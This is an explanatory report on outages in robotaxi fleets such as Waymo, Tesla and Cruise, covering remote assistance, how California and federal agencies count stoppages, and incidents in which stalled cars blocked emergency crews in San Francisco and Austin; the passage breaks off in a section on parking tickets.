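# Outages in early driverless car fleets and how they change as the systems mature

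## How a driverless fleet works and what counts as an outage

A driverless taxi, or robotaxi, carries passengers on public roads with no human driver inside. One company runs many of these cars as a fleet, and they share software, servers, support staff and depots. Occasionally a car stops in traffic and cannot continue. Usually only one car stops and blocks a lane for a while, but dozens or even hundreds of cars from one fleet have stopped together. These failures may become rarer as a fleet gains experience, but the fleet usually grows too, so a fault in something the cars share can stop more of them.

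Alphabet's Waymo, which began in 2009 as Google's self-driving project, leads the American market. Its service was open to the public in 14 cities by September 2026 (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*), and its fleet had roughly 4,000 cars that October (Stumpf, 2026, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*). Cruise, a General Motors company, lost its California permit after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian 20 feet in October 2023. It never regained permission to run without a driver there (California State Assembly, 2026, *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations*), and its taxi service no longer exists. Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the Chinese technology company Baidu, has had a fleet-wide outage in Wuhan. Tesla opened a service in Austin, Texas, in 2025. At the end of that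 year, Insurance Journal described Tesla and Amazon's Zoox as racing to expand in several cities.

### One trip and the parts behind it

A rider requests a car in an app, and the operator's dispatch servers pick one and send it the pickup point. The operator also centrally sets the cars' operating domain, which is the places, road types, weather and hours in which they may drive themselves. According to Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004* (2026), a filing to California's public utilities regulator, the company's domain in the state includes every road type, speed limit and hour of the day, along with rain and fog, but excludes roads widely covered by snow or ice. The company adds that it can tighten these limits at any time for some or all of its cars.

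Once the car is moving, equipment on board does the driving. Cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) feed a computer, and its software works out where the car is, what surrounds it and which path to take. The software also uses a detailed three-dimensional map that the company prepares in advance. To choose a place to pull over, for instance, Waymo's system combines what the sensors currently detect, such as a free stretch of kerb, with information from the map, such as the type of road. It uses the same method for ordinary drop-offs and for stops after something has gone wrong.

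Each car connects to its operator over a mobile data link. The link carries trip instructions, camera images and requests for help, but the onboard system can steer and brake without it. Waymo divides its support staff into several teams. Remote assistants answer questions from the driving software. An event response team handles collisions and talks to police and fire crews. Roadside crews retrieve cars that cannot continue, and the company sometimes hires tow trucks as well. Waymo tells riders that a crew will reach a stranded car within a few minutes, which is plausible only while few cars are stranded at once. The cars are all electric and return to depots between trips for charging, cleaning and repair.

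A broken sensor or a flat battery normally stops one car. Dispatch servers, the mobile network, support staff and depots serve many cars, so a problem with any of them can affect a city or a whole fleet. Each car carries its own copy of the software and maps, but the copies are alike, so they share any errors. An error may stay hidden for months until a particular road or event triggers it.

### Why a car in doubt usually stops

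Unlike a car with driver assistance, a driverless car cannot hand control back to a person at the wheel. SAE J3016, the engineering standard that defines the levels of automation, deals with this through the minimal risk condition. The *Order to Adopt*, the California Department of Motor Vehicles' rules of April 2026, defines this as "a stable, stopped condition" that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. At level 4, the level of today's robotaxis, the driving system has to reach that condition by itself.

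Waymo wrote in *Fleet response* (2024) that its system resolves the vast majority of ambiguous situations without help, often because the scene changes while the car waits. If a situation stays ambiguous, the car slows or stops and the software sends a request to a remote assistant.

A lost connection has much the same result. Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, told the US Senate that a truck whose request went unanswered would carry out a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway (Interiano, 2026, *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*). The robotaxi developer Motional wrote to the Senate that if the link drops during a support session, the car moves to or stays in a safe position and comes to a controlled stop.

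Philip Koopman, a specialist in autonomous-vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, argued in AutoVision News' *AVSC Best Practice Defines Differences Between Remote Assistance & Remote Driving* that remote assistance keeps cars available but does not make them safe. He therefore considers frequent requests for help a cost problem, and sees the danger in cars that need help but don't request it. That seems right for a single car, but in a city, a stop that protects the passengers can obstruct everyone else. During the San Francisco blackout of December 2025, the mayor heard that Waymo cars were blocking emergency vehicles, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025).

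### Remote assistance and remote driving

Remote assistance means that staff elsewhere answer queries from a car or suggest a path while the car keeps control of its own driving. The best practice from the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an industry body, likewise limits remote assistance to guidance and suggestions, without direct control of the vehicle (AVSC, 2023). Waymo gives the example of a construction site with oddly placed cones. The software sends a query about which lane the cones close. An agent looks at live video from the outside cameras and a 3D view of what the car has detected, rewinds the video if necessary, and answers. In harder cases, the agent proposes a path. The software checks any advice against the sensor data and can reject it.

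A remote driver brakes, steers and accelerates the car in real time. Waymo says it has never used remote driving on American roads. Some of its US staff could prompt a stopped car to move forward at 2 mph to clear a lane, but had done so only in training, according to Reuters' *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026). Tesla told the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey that it allows remote driving at up to 10 mph, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, the office's inquiry into seven American operators. The newsletter Changing Lanes reports that Apollo Go uses remote driving and that Zoox, like Waymo, does not.

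The two methods depend on the data link in different ways. The companies that gave Senator Markey's office figures reported average one-way delays of roughly 100 to 300 milliseconds, and the office cited research suggesting that 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. A car doing 30 mph covers about four metres in that time. For a car that has already stopped, the wait for a free assistant matters much more than a delay that short. Waymo said in *Advice, not control* (2026) that about 70 assistants were on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. That ratio works if few cars need help at once. Outsiders cannot tell how much spare capacity it leaves, because all seven companies refused to tell Markey's office how often their cars receive help.

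Remote assistance can fail even when the assistant answers promptly. Markey's office points to a federal investigation of a Waymo car that passed a school bus with its stop sign out after a remote assistant gave it wrong information. The software can also reject an assistant's advice. After the San Francisco blackout, Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar of automated driving, speculated in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that the software might have rejected all of the assistants' suggestions, which would leave a car stuck even while it was in contact with them. This was one of several possibilities he raised.

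### A stop at the kerb and a stop in the lane

California's definition of a minimal risk condition does not specify where the car should stop, and the right place depends on the road and the fault. Connected Automated Driving's *Minimal risk condition*, an entry in a European glossary, gives two examples. A motorway car with a minor sensor fault might pull onto the hard shoulder, while a slow urban shuttle with a damaged forward lidar might have to stop immediately.

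This looseness makes it hard to say when a stop is a failure. An essay from Stanford Law School's Center for Internet and Society (Stanford CIS, 2022) proposes separating the condition a car *can* attain from the condition one should *expect* of it. Suppose a driveshaft snaps in heavy traffic, or a blizzard closes the road. No driver could reach the shoulder, so a stop in the lane is the best that anyone could attain or expect. Now suppose a collision with a deer destroys key sensors. The car can still drive and the shoulder is clear, but the system can no longer detect that. Stopping in the lane may be the best this system can do, but it is less than one should expect, so the essay counts it as a failure of the driving system.

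According to the essay, the standard is circular without some such floor, because every system would always reach the minimal risk condition if that condition were whatever state the system reached. Stanford CIS admits a weakness in the proposal, since engineers cannot always say whether a part belongs to the driving system or to the rest of the car. A brake actuator, for example, could belong to either. The test still gives a clear answer for most of the stops that matter in a city. A dead data link or a dark traffic signal leaves the car mechanically sound and the road open, so a car that sits in the lane for a long time has failed, even if stopping was the most cautious thing its software could do.

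California now has a narrower legal term, "vehicle immobilization", which the California DMV defines as a stop in an active travel lane after which someone must retrieve the driverless car or drive it, in person or remotely. A car that blocks a lane for ten minutes and then moves off on a remote assistant's advice does not meet that definition. The industry also published a taxonomy of stopped conditions, AVSC (2025), nine days before the San Francisco blackout.

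### Rate, severity and shared causes

The failure rate is the number of failures divided by exposure, usually miles driven or trips. Severity is how much harm one failure does, measured by the number of cars affected, how long it lasts, and any blocked services, damage or injuries. The total number of failures is the rate multiplied by the exposure, so it can rise while the rate falls. In February 2026 Waymo reported more than four million miles a week. If cars failed once every 100,000 miles (a made-up figure), that would mean about 40 failures a week. If the rate then halved while the mileage quadrupled, there would be about 80.

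Neither number is enough to estimate how many cars will fail on the worst day, because that also depends on whether the failures are independent. A common-cause failure is one fault or outside event that disables many units at once. A fleet-wide outage is a period in which many cars in one fleet stop or lose service for a shared reason.

Two invented fleets of 1,000 cars, both running day and night, show how much this matters. In fleet A, each car has a one-in-10,000 chance of stopping in any given hour, independently of the others. That produces about 876 stops spread over a year, and the chance that even ten cars stop in the same hour is far below one in a trillion. Fleet B has no independent faults, but once a year a server failure stops every car, which counts as 1,000 stops. The two fleets have similar rates of stops per mile, yet a city would barely notice fleet A's failures and would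 remember fleet B's for years. Real fleets have both kinds of fault, and an engineering team can remove most of the independent ones without reducing the shared ones.

### Three meanings of "maturing"

People who call a fleet more mature may mean that it has driven more miles. More driving reveals rare situations and faults, but engineers still have to fix the faults.

They may instead mean that the software has improved. Motional gave rare figures on this in its letter to the Senate. Unusual static obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022, but about 6% by March 2026, after work on lane changes and other avoidance manoeuvres. The drop is good evidence that the company dealt with one kind of difficulty, but weak evidence about the overall need for help, since Motional gave no totals and the share could have shrunk because other kinds of request multiplied.

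Or they may mean that the service has expanded to more cars, more cities, and more kinds of road and weather. In October 2026 Waymo was adding nearly 250 square miles in five areas within a week, according to *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* (Lambert, 2026), and Stumpf relayed a plan to reach 20,000 cars by the end of 2027. Such growth can work against the other two. New streets present situations the software has not encountered, and each added car may need an assistant, a server or a tow truck at the same moment as the rest.

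Asking whether driverless fleets become more reliable as they mature therefore means asking whether failures per mile fall, whether the total number of failures falls, and whether the worst outages shrink.

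## How failures are counted and what the counts miss

Answering any of those questions requires a count of failures, and no single public record provides one. Federal and state agencies, cities and the companies each record part of what happens, but they differ in what triggers a report and in whether their data can be used to calculate failures per mile. All the measures below are American, so none covers Apollo Go in China.

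### Interventions by test drivers

The oldest measure is the disengagement, a switch from self-driving to control by a human test driver. Since 2014, California has required companies with testing permits to report their disengagements and test miles every year, so anyone can work out a rate. Companies logged more than 9 million test miles in the year to November 2025, according to the California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test Miles* (2026). The department says the reports "are not designed for comparative analysis across companies". A company that tells its test drivers to take over early will log more disengagements than one with the same software that lets them wait longer.

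For robotaxis, the larger problem is that companies don't have to report disengagements under a deployment permit, which commercial services use. In the same twelve months, Waymo's passenger service in California covered about 62 million miles, including driving between trips. That figure is the sum of monthly totals that the data site Platform Aeronaut compiled from state filings. Disengagement reports therefore cover almost none of the driving in which robotaxis strand passengers and block streets. They also leave out tests in other states, on private roads and in simulation.

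California is replacing this measure under rules the department announced in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* requires a company to report each time a test driver takes over because of a system failure, meaning a malfunction in the driving system or elsewhere in the car that prevents the system from driving reliably. The requirement starts 120 days after the rules take effect, so it began no earlier than late August 2026. The new count looks narrower than the old one. It may leave out takeovers that used to count as disengagements, such as when a test driver disliked a lane change but nothing had malfunctioned.

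### Crash reports and the blocked fire engine

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, collects crash reports under a 2021 Standing General Order. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which licenses robotaxi companies to carry passengers, summarised the order's terms in its *Decision Adopting New Data Reporting Requirements for Autonomous Vehicles Deployment* (2024). Companies had to report any collision that caused injury or property damage if the driving system was in use within 30 seconds of it. Deadlines ranged from one day to the middle of the following month, depending on the crash's severity. The order covers both commercial service and testing, but it does not require companies to report mileage, so researchers have to get that from other sources.

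NHTSA issued a new version of its order in June 2025 and has proposed collecting the data for three more years, which Consumer Reports supports. California's testing rules require companies to keep filing the report set out in the June 2025 version even if NHTSA withdraws the order, so at least that part of the state's data series should continue.

Failure counts can leave out a blocked fire engine. If a robotaxi stops across a narrow street and holds up an engine for ten minutes without a collision, the company has no crash to report. If the fire spreads in the meantime, the fire department records the damage as fire damage. Something similar happened during the San Francisco blackout of December 2025. According to the *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), one Waymo car blocked a fire unit on its way to a fire and another delayed an ambulance by 40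 minutes. The agency mentions no collision in either case.

A fleet's crash rate can fall while its cars block more streets. The two may be linked, because a car that stops whenever it is unsure will probably hit fewer things but block traffic more often.

### California's stoppage events

CPUC's 2024 decision, number 24-11-002, created the first measure aimed at stops themselves. Its staff had proposed a report for every minimal risk condition. Cruise, Waymo and Zoox wanted to report only the cars that needed manual retrieval, while San Francisco thought that even a record of every call for remote assistance could help. CPUC settled on something in between. A stoppage event meets three criteria:

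1. A car operating under a CPUC permit has stopped.
2. It cannot proceed without outside assistance.
3. The stop lasts at least a set time.

Stops for red lights, for other road users and for passengers getting in or out do not count. The clock starts when the car first stops, even if the stop began as routine, and runs until the car moves again. Outside assistance ranges from a remote assistant's advice to a police officer driving the car.

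The set time is two minutes for individual records and 30 seconds for fleet statistics. For each two-minute stop in passenger service, the company reports the start and end times, the coordinates, whether a passenger was on board and how the stop ended. It also reports whether the car blocked a traffic lane, a cycle lane, public transport or an emergency vehicle on a call. The fleet statistics, broken down by month, include the average and median length of stops, the number of manual removals and the share of stops that needed one. The decision does not list the total number of 30-second stops, but dividing the number of removals by the share of stops that needed one would give a rough figure.

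Companies file all this every quarter, along with their trips and miles, so CPUC staff can calculate both a rate and several kinds of severity. In principle, this makes the filings the best public measure. But the required fields do not include a cause, which is a serious gap for studying fleet-wide outages. If a server fault stops 100 cars, the filing contains 100 separate rows, and an analyst has to infer the connection from the times and places.

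Waymo (2026) raised a different objection in a filing to the CPUC. It argued that without an expert's review of each stop, it isn't always clear whether the car needed the help it received. A car waiting at a congested merge might request and receive advice, then move because a gap opened. Waymo said its count for the blackout, 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, may have included ordinary traffic delays like this.

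This objection is fair if the count is meant to measure software faults, but much weaker if it is meant to measure obstruction, since the people behind the car are delayed the same two minutes either way. The second criterion can also make the count too low. A car that blocks a lane but never asks for help, because its software misclassifies the situation as ordinary traffic, might not qualify.

### Immobilisations and the other new state reports

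The DMV's new measure, the vehicle immobilisation, mostly avoids Waymo's objection, because a remote assistant's advice alone does not trigger a report. The DMV's and CPUC's counts will differ a good deal. A car with a flat battery that a crew tows from the kerb is a stoppage event for CPUC but not an immobilisation, because it was not in a travel lane. A stalled car that a firefighter has to drive out of a lane after 90 seconds is an immobilisation, but the stop is too short for CPUC's two-minute record.

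The DMV planned for companies to report immobilisations from both driverless testing and commercial service. *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* also requires an applicant for a driverless commercial permit to submit its immobilisations from the previous 12 months, along with its test miles and crash reports. The department could then calculate an immobilisation rate before granting the permit.

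The 2026 package also covers miles driven, hard braking during tests and police notices. According to the legal blog Inside Global Tech, officers have been able since July 2026 to issue a notice when they see an apparent traffic violation by a driverless car, and the company must answer it within 72 hours. A stalled car could receive a notice, but only if an officer sees it.

### The dispute over publication

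When CPUC adopted the stoppage definition, it put off deciding whether companies could keep the data secret. The blackout revived the question. At a hearing on 9 January 2026, Waymo's lawyer declined to say how many cars had stalled, citing "trade secret" concerns, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). Three days later, in CPUC's *E-Mail Ruling Party Responses to Questions from January 6, 2026 E-Mail Ruling* (2026), a judge told any company that wanted secrecy to file a motion with a detailed supporting declaration. Waymo released its total at the end of the month but said this did not waive its confidentiality claims over the quarterly reports.

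SFMTA wants CPUC to make the number, duration and location of stops public. The city cannot see the detailed filings, so it does not know how long the stops lasted or how close they were to emergency facilities or transit lines. It would use the data to plan for disasters and design exercises with the companies. It also fears a repeat of the ride-hailing companies' confidentiality claims, which it says have led to more than a decade of litigation. In another filing, SFMTA cites CPUC's earlier rulings on such claims by Uber and Lyft.

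A competitor could use a full record of stops to learn where Waymo's software performs poorly, and this is presumably part of the company's concern. But anyone on the pavement can see where a car has stopped and for how long, so San Francisco seems to have a strong case for the three facts it asks for. Waymo and an industry association had also warned that the public might misread data on routine stops. The CPUC called that concern premature in 2024 because its staff could still choose what to release and in what form.

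CPUC does not appear to have settled the matter. The proposed *Track 1A Decision* (2026), circulated in September, covers exemptions, permit reinstatement, operating domains, airports and purpose-built vehicles, but has no section on confidentiality. There seems to be no usable public data on stoppages over time. The public parts of the filings give trips, miles, collisions and complaints, and Platform Aeronaut warns that whole tables may be blank while confidentiality claims are under review. A single total from one blackout cannot show whether stoppages per mile have risen or fallen.

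### City logs and recalls

San Francisco compiled its own record of the blackout from calls to 311 (the city's non-emergency line) and 911, and from reports by fire chiefs and transit operators. It counted multiple calls about the same incident once and excluded complaints without a specific location. The city counted 42 incidents, compared with Waymo's 1,593 stoppage events over roughly the same hours. SFMTA also found at least four incidents in which emergency crews had moved cars, while Waymo was aware of two.

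SFMTA says its figures are well below the true totals because staff put running the service ahead of paperwork. A log like this probably misses the most on the worst days, which matter for measuring severity. But it records consequences that the companies may never learn of, such as a late ambulance or a dispatcher stuck on hold.

When a manufacturer finds a safety defect, it must notify NHTSA and state in the recall filing how many vehicles may have the defect. For a fault in shared software, that can be the entire fleet, even if only one car ever failed. The recall count therefore shows how far a fault could have spread, but it is a poor measure of how often the fault stopped a car. Power cuts and mobile network failures don't normally lead to a recall unless they expose a defect in the cars.

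### Trends that come from the reporting

Any of these series can rise or fall without a change in the cars. The reporting rule for CPUC's stoppage data, for example, changed near the start of the series. For January to March 2025, commercial operators had to report every stop of two minutes or more, whether or not the car needed help. The full, narrower definition applied from April, so the count should have dropped then even if the cars behaved as before.

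The CPUC also switched to calendar quarters at about that time, and the last filing for 2024 covers four months. In Platform Aeronaut's figures, Waymo's total California trips fell by 2% between that filing and the next, but the monthly average rose by 31%. Comparing total failures across the two filings would be just as misleading.

Redaction can make a failure rate look worse by hiding miles or better by hiding failures. Most of Platform Aeronaut's monthly totals for 2026 are partial sums because at least one filing withholds the figure. Passengers per trip also jumped without explanation, from 1.26 in March 2026 to 1.56 in April, when a new filing begins. A change in counting or redaction seems a more likely cause than riders suddenly travelling in larger groups.

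City logs and complaints depend on people bothering to report. Residents may stop calling about stalled cars once they get used to them, or call more after a news story. One measure also can't substitute for another. Robotaxi Tracker's *CPUC Quarterly Reports* shows Waymo's complaint rate falling and its collision rate rising for the last quarter of 2025.

The table shows what each measure can reveal about how often failures happen, how severe a single failure is and how large a fleet-wide outage is.

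| Measure | Frequency | Severity of one failure | Size of a fleet-wide outage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagements | Per test mile, within one company | No | No |
| System failures (from 2026) | Malfunctions with a test driver on board | No | No |
| Federal crash reports | Crashes only, with mileage from another source | Injuries and damage | No |
| Stoppage events | Yes, per mile or trip, but the data are not public | Duration, location and what the car blocked | Yes, if an analyst groups stops by time and place |
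| Immobilisations (from 2026) | Stops in a lane that needed a driver or retrieval | Partly, since minor stops do not count | Only the cars that needed a driver or retrieval |
| City logs | No, because reporting effort varies | Delays to emergency services and transit | A minimum |
| Recalls | No | The hazard that the defect creates | Cars that share the defect, whether or not they stopped |

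## Single cars that stop and block the road

In a large city, individual robotaxis can stop and block lanes several times on an ordinary day, occasionally delaying an ambulance. If experience makes fleets more reliable, the improvement should appear first in these stops, because engineers can study each one and change the software.

### From the first stop to a clear lane

A typical stall might start when a delivery van blocks the lane and oncoming traffic fills the next one. The car waits, and if nothing changes, it contacts a remote assistant for advice. It then either drives on or stays there until somebody retrieves it. Cruise said in Fortune's *Waymo and Cruise ditched safety drivers* (2023) that its cars sometimes "enter a fail state" and pause for extended periods.

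Delays can build up at every step, starting before anyone knows about the problem. The cars often do not detect that they are in trouble, Koopman said in The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026), a reprint from the New York Times. Something similar seems to have happened in Dallas, where a Tesla missed the same left turn four times and kept doubling back around the block. According to Reuters' *Tesla’s robotaxi rollout features Texas-sized wait times* (2026), it made the turn soon after the passenger, a reporter, described the problem to a remote attendant. Once a car does request help, it has to wait for a free assistant. If the assistant's advice fails, a crew has to drive to the car, often through the traffic jam behind it.

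SFMTA described to the CPUC the procedure fire crews follow when a driverless car is in their way. They first try hand signals, then talk to the company through the car's outside speaker and microphone. If the company cannot move the car remotely, it can release the controls so a firefighter can drive the car away.

Moving a stalled car can be quick. When stalled Waymos held up traffic around the San Francisco mayor's inauguration party in January 2025, police unlocked them and drove them off, according to SFist (2025). Getting help from the company can take much longer. On 8 June 2025, city dispatchers spent 38 minutes on five calls to Waymo's hotline for emergency crews without getting an effective response. SFMTA says Waymo dealt with the problem only after the mayor sent a text message.

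### What stops the cars

Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, said in April 2026 that the company's robotaxis get "paranoid" and stuck because Tesla programs them for maximum safety, according to Insurance Journal's *Tesla’s Robotaxi Falls Short With Long Waits and Stalled Rides* (2026). He said some will not cross railway tracks, some cannot deal with a broken traffic light, and some circle endlessly when construction closes a road.

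Hand signals are an older and more persistent trigger. A company can map the fixed position of a traffic light, but an officer may stand anywhere and wave a car through a red light. The software has to recognise the officer, interpret the gesture and let it override the signal. Lieutenant William White of the Austin police told city council members in April 2026 that his department had seen cars struggle with this since July 2023, according to The Austin Chronicle. He said the cars still obeyed traffic lights more than they obeyed officers. The fault remained after nearly three years of driving and software updates, although White's remarks do not show whether it had become rarer.

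A car can also block the road during a pick-up or drop-off if it stops in the lane instead of in an empty space near the rider. It then stays there until the rider gets in or out, and some riders fall asleep and do not get out. Austin recorded 99 emergency calls about sleeping passengers in Waymo's first nine months there, according to Transport Topics' *Robotaxi passengers are falling asleep, prompting 911 calls*. Remote assistants first try to wake the rider through the car's speakers, and company protocols often require them to call 911 if the rider does not answer. Waymo told CNN that it had cut the emergency calls it makes about passengers by more than half, SFist (2026) reported. If that figure refers to the total, calls per trip must have fallen further, because the number of trips was growing quickly.

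Remote advice cannot repair a serious hardware fault or free a physically trapped car, so someone normally has to retrieve the car in person. In October 2025, a Waymo reversed over a hose at a fire in Austin and got stuck when the hose filled with pressurised water.

### What San Francisco recorded

San Francisco's agencies have logged stalled cars since 2022, but they have changed their categories and sources, so the counts do not form one continuous series. They documented at least 92 incidents between late May and December 2022, according to Planetizen's *San Francisco Officials Detail Self-Driving Car ‘Mayhem’ in Letter to State* (2023). On the night of 23 September, five Cruise cars blocked lanes on Mission Street and held up a bus for 45 minutes.

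Muni, the city's transit service, had at least 12 reported incidents with Cruise and Waymo cars from September 2022 to the beginning of March 2023. The incidents delayed passengers by more than 80 minutes in total, according to Gizmodo, and eight were captured on video. If the Mission Street jam was one of the 12, it caused more than half of the recorded delay. The average of about seven minutes per incident would then overstate the typical delay and understate the longest.

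Reports multiplied in 2023 as Cruise and Waymo ran more cars without drivers. The City and County of San Francisco (2023) told NHTSA that it had processed reports of 431 incidents involving driverless Cruise cars by 16 August. Its filing 11 months earlier had listed 48 incidents, in which cars blocked lanes for minutes to hours. In September, the county's transportation authority, SFCTA (2023), put the total for both companies at more than 600 incidents that interfered with traffic, transit or emergency services. Cruise had driven about 3 million driverless miles in the city and Waymo about 1 million, so there were roughly 150 reported incidents per million miles.

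Fire department crews filed significantly fewer reports of interference the next year, but a senior chief was not sure that the cars had improved, according to Understanding AI's *Waymo’s investments in San Francisco may be paying off*. Crews do not have to report every incident. Cruise, which had driven three-quarters of the miles, had also left the streets by then, so the number of reports should have dropped even if Waymo's cars behaved exactly as before.

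Fast Company obtained records from the city's traffic management centre for 2024 to 2026. Staff there call Waymo when one of its cars blocks a street. They first filed these cases as "unplanned stops" and later under a new heading, "Driverless Car Incidents". According to *Waymos Are a Huge Drain on Public Resources, Government Data Shows* (Wilkins, 2026), the calls have averaged about 20 minutes since 2024 and show no sign of getting shorter.

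Call length only roughly indicates clearance time, since a car may have blocked the lane for a while before anyone called. The average also covers only the stops the centre heard about, and Waymo's assistants probably resolve most of the easy ones before that. If the company got better at resolving easy stops, a growing share of calls would concern hard ones, and the average could stay flat despite the progress. Even so, the records don't show that hard-to-clear stalls have become less severe. Waymo told Fast Company that it had established closer communication with the city's emergency officials and was developing ways to work more smoothly with transit workers.

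The number of incidents per day has risen since 2022, but the number per mile may have fallen. In 2022 the city documented about three incidents a week. SFMTA found six reported incidents on Saturday 13 December 2025 alone, which it called a more typical weekend day than the Saturday of the blackout. At the 2023 rate of 150 incidents per million miles, six incidents would correspond to 40,000 miles of driving. Waymo's passenger service probably drove more than that per day in San Francisco, since it averaged about 170,000 miles a day across California in the year to November 2025. The evidence for an improvement is thin, because it rests on one Saturday, the six incidents may not cover the whole day, and reporting habits may have changed.

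### Interference with emergency crews

Fire and police crews are affected by the total number of cars that get in their way, whatever the rate per mile. By August 2023, San Francisco's fire department had logged about 50 written reports of interference that year, according to the City and County of San Francisco's *Driverless AV Safety and First Responders* (2023). Some cars blocked fire engines on the road or at the station door, and others drove into areas where crews were working.

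In 2026, officials from San Francisco and Austin complained to NHTSA about Waymo's cars in a private meeting. WIRED's *Emergency First Responders Say Waymos Are Getting Worse* drew on a recording of the meeting. San Francisco's officials spoke of "backsliding" after earlier improvements, and the head of the fire department said Waymos were now frequently blocking station exits, according to a summary by AI Directory. Waymo's larger fleet could explain at least part of this change.

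On 1 March 2026, a gunman killed three people and injured 15 near a bar on Austin's West Sixth Street. The first 911 call came at 1:58 am, and about eight minutes later a Waymo on its way to a passenger stopped across Nueces Street in the middle of a U-turn. It blocked an ambulance, which took another route. A police officer scanned a QR code on the car to contact Waymo's staff, according to Axios' *Austin shooting puts spotlight on Waymo* (2026). He then switched off the self-driving system and drove the car into a garage. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that he did this less than a minute and a half after arriving, and that officials saw no significant effect on patients' care.

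A second blockage, minutes later, lasted longer. Four or five Waymos stood at Sixth and Guadalupe streets, and ambulances queued behind them. Police and firefighters waved the cars on for several minutes while the traffic light went through several cycles, The Austin Chronicle reported. The cars moved only after the crews contacted Waymo's remote assistants.

Waymo could have avoided both blockages by keeping its cars away. The city expects companies to set up a geofence, a virtual boundary that their cars will not cross, about 1,000 feet around a major emergency. Waymo's was much smaller and came late. A council member said the company took about half an hour to exclude its cars from the area after dispatchers asked, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin 6th Street shooting*. Better recognition of hand signals would have helped, but so would a faster response by Waymo's staff, which does not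 require better driving software.

Waymo sent nobody to the council's hearing in April. It said it had given city and state officials a detailed, confidential account and would improve its emergency procedures, according to Texas Public Radio's *Austin first responders highlight concerns with self-driving vehicles during emergencies* (2026).

TechCrunch had identified at least six emergencies in which police or firefighters had to drive Waymos away themselves, according to The Machine Herald's *Waymo Robotaxis Force First Responders Into Roadside Assistance Role* (2026). In June, an officer moved another Waymo that was blocking the way to a gas explosion at an apartment building.

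On 8 July, NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, wrote to all developers of driverless systems about "a clear pattern" of interference with emergency crews (NHTSA, 2026). He called the inability to respond properly to emergency scenes a "functional insufficiency", a safety engineering term for a design that falls short even when every part works. He also rejected the industry's usual label for such events, writing that emergency scenes "are not rare or extreme 'edge cases.'"

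The dispute over the label "edge case" is partly about whether one counts encounters per car or across the fleet. A single robotaxi may go a long time without encountering a fire crew at work, but San Francisco's fire department answers about 507 calls on an average day, so a fleet of a thousand cars will encounter its crews often. Matthew Raifman, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, told the New York Times that some of these situations are edge cases for autonomous vehicles but not for transportation. Waymo told the newspaper in response that its rate of edge cases was falling as it expanded. The claim is plausible, but the company gave no figures, and a falling rate would not resolve Morrison's complaint if the total was rising.

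Morrison promised only to schedule meetings by the end of July to hear the companies' solutions, though The Next Web's *NHTSA demands autonomous vehicle companies fix first responder interference* described that date as a deadline for fixes. By mid-August the agency had met several of the companies. The problem persisted in November, when a Waymo in San Francisco tried to get around police cars that were holding back traffic, according to Woodard (2026), in *Waymo Encounters Police Blockade And Speeds Right By*. That car wrongly kept going, and a company that makes its cars less hesitant around flashing lights to stop them blocking ambulances risks more errors of this kind.

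### Tesla's stalled rides and long waits in Texas

Tesla had only 59 robotaxis across Austin, Dallas and Houston in June 2026. Most of what outsiders know about their failures comes from reporters and customers. A Bloomberg reporter's car arrived at a showroom in Austin but did not start the trip. Its screen showed an error message, and a remote assistant advised hailing another car, which was 13 minutes away. Insurance Journal reports that another of the reporter's rides ended in an alley, where the car briefly blocked a truck.

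*Tesla 'Robotaxi' sold a 66-minute 2.3-mile ride* (Lambert, 2026) reports that by August, some of the loudest complaints came from Tesla's own enthusiasts. According to 凤凰网's *特斯拉Robotaxi接连翻车* (2026), a Chinese summary of Lambert's report, one enthusiast's robotaxi missed his drop-off point until a remote operator took over, and two days later he filmed a robotaxi stuck in the middle of a road.

A Cybercab, Tesla's purpose-built robotaxi, also stopped around the corner from the broadcaster Jeremy Clarkson and stayed there while its onboard assistant said it was already moving, according to Potter, in *Jeremy Clarkson Exposes Alarming Flaws During Tesla Cybercab Ride*. The Cybercab has no steering wheel or pedals, so a police officer could not drive it away as the officer in Austin did with the Waymo.

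Long waits and detours are a different problem, since they inconvenience the rider but do not block the road. A Reuters reporter checked Tesla's app in Austin eight times a day for three weeks in April. The wait exceeded 15 minutes about half the time, and in 27% of checks no car was available. In Dallas, a trip that normally takes 20 minutes took another reporter nearly two hours, including 36 minutes of searching for a car. *Tesla Cybercab turns 10-minute Austin trip into 70-minute detour* (Lambert, 2026) reports that the detour, in September, happened because the Cybercab could not use highways. These cases point to a small fleet and a narrow operating domain.

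These anecdotes can't be turned into a failure rate, because nobody knows how many trips were uneventful. Safety monitors also still ride in some of Tesla's cars and sometimes take the wheel when a car cannot merge back into traffic, according to The Next Web's *Robotaxis are scaling faster than they can fix the problems*. They may be preventing stalls that would have happened in a driverless car. Musk called cases of stuck cars "convenience issues", but Bryant Walker Smith told Bloomberg that they were likely signs that the technology was not ready. Tesla did not respond to questions from Reuters or Bloomberg.

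### Parking tickets as a test of a rising count

Parking tickets are one of the few records that come from a consistent source and cover several years. Waymo's cars received 589 tickets in San Francisco in 2024, 4,178 in 2025 and 4,131 from January to 19 July 2026, according to Gazetteer SF's *Waymo has been slapped with more than 8,300 parking tickets* (2026). A car can get a ticket without stalling. The violations in 2024 ranged from blocking traffic to parking in prohibited areas, and a car can do either while its software works as intended.

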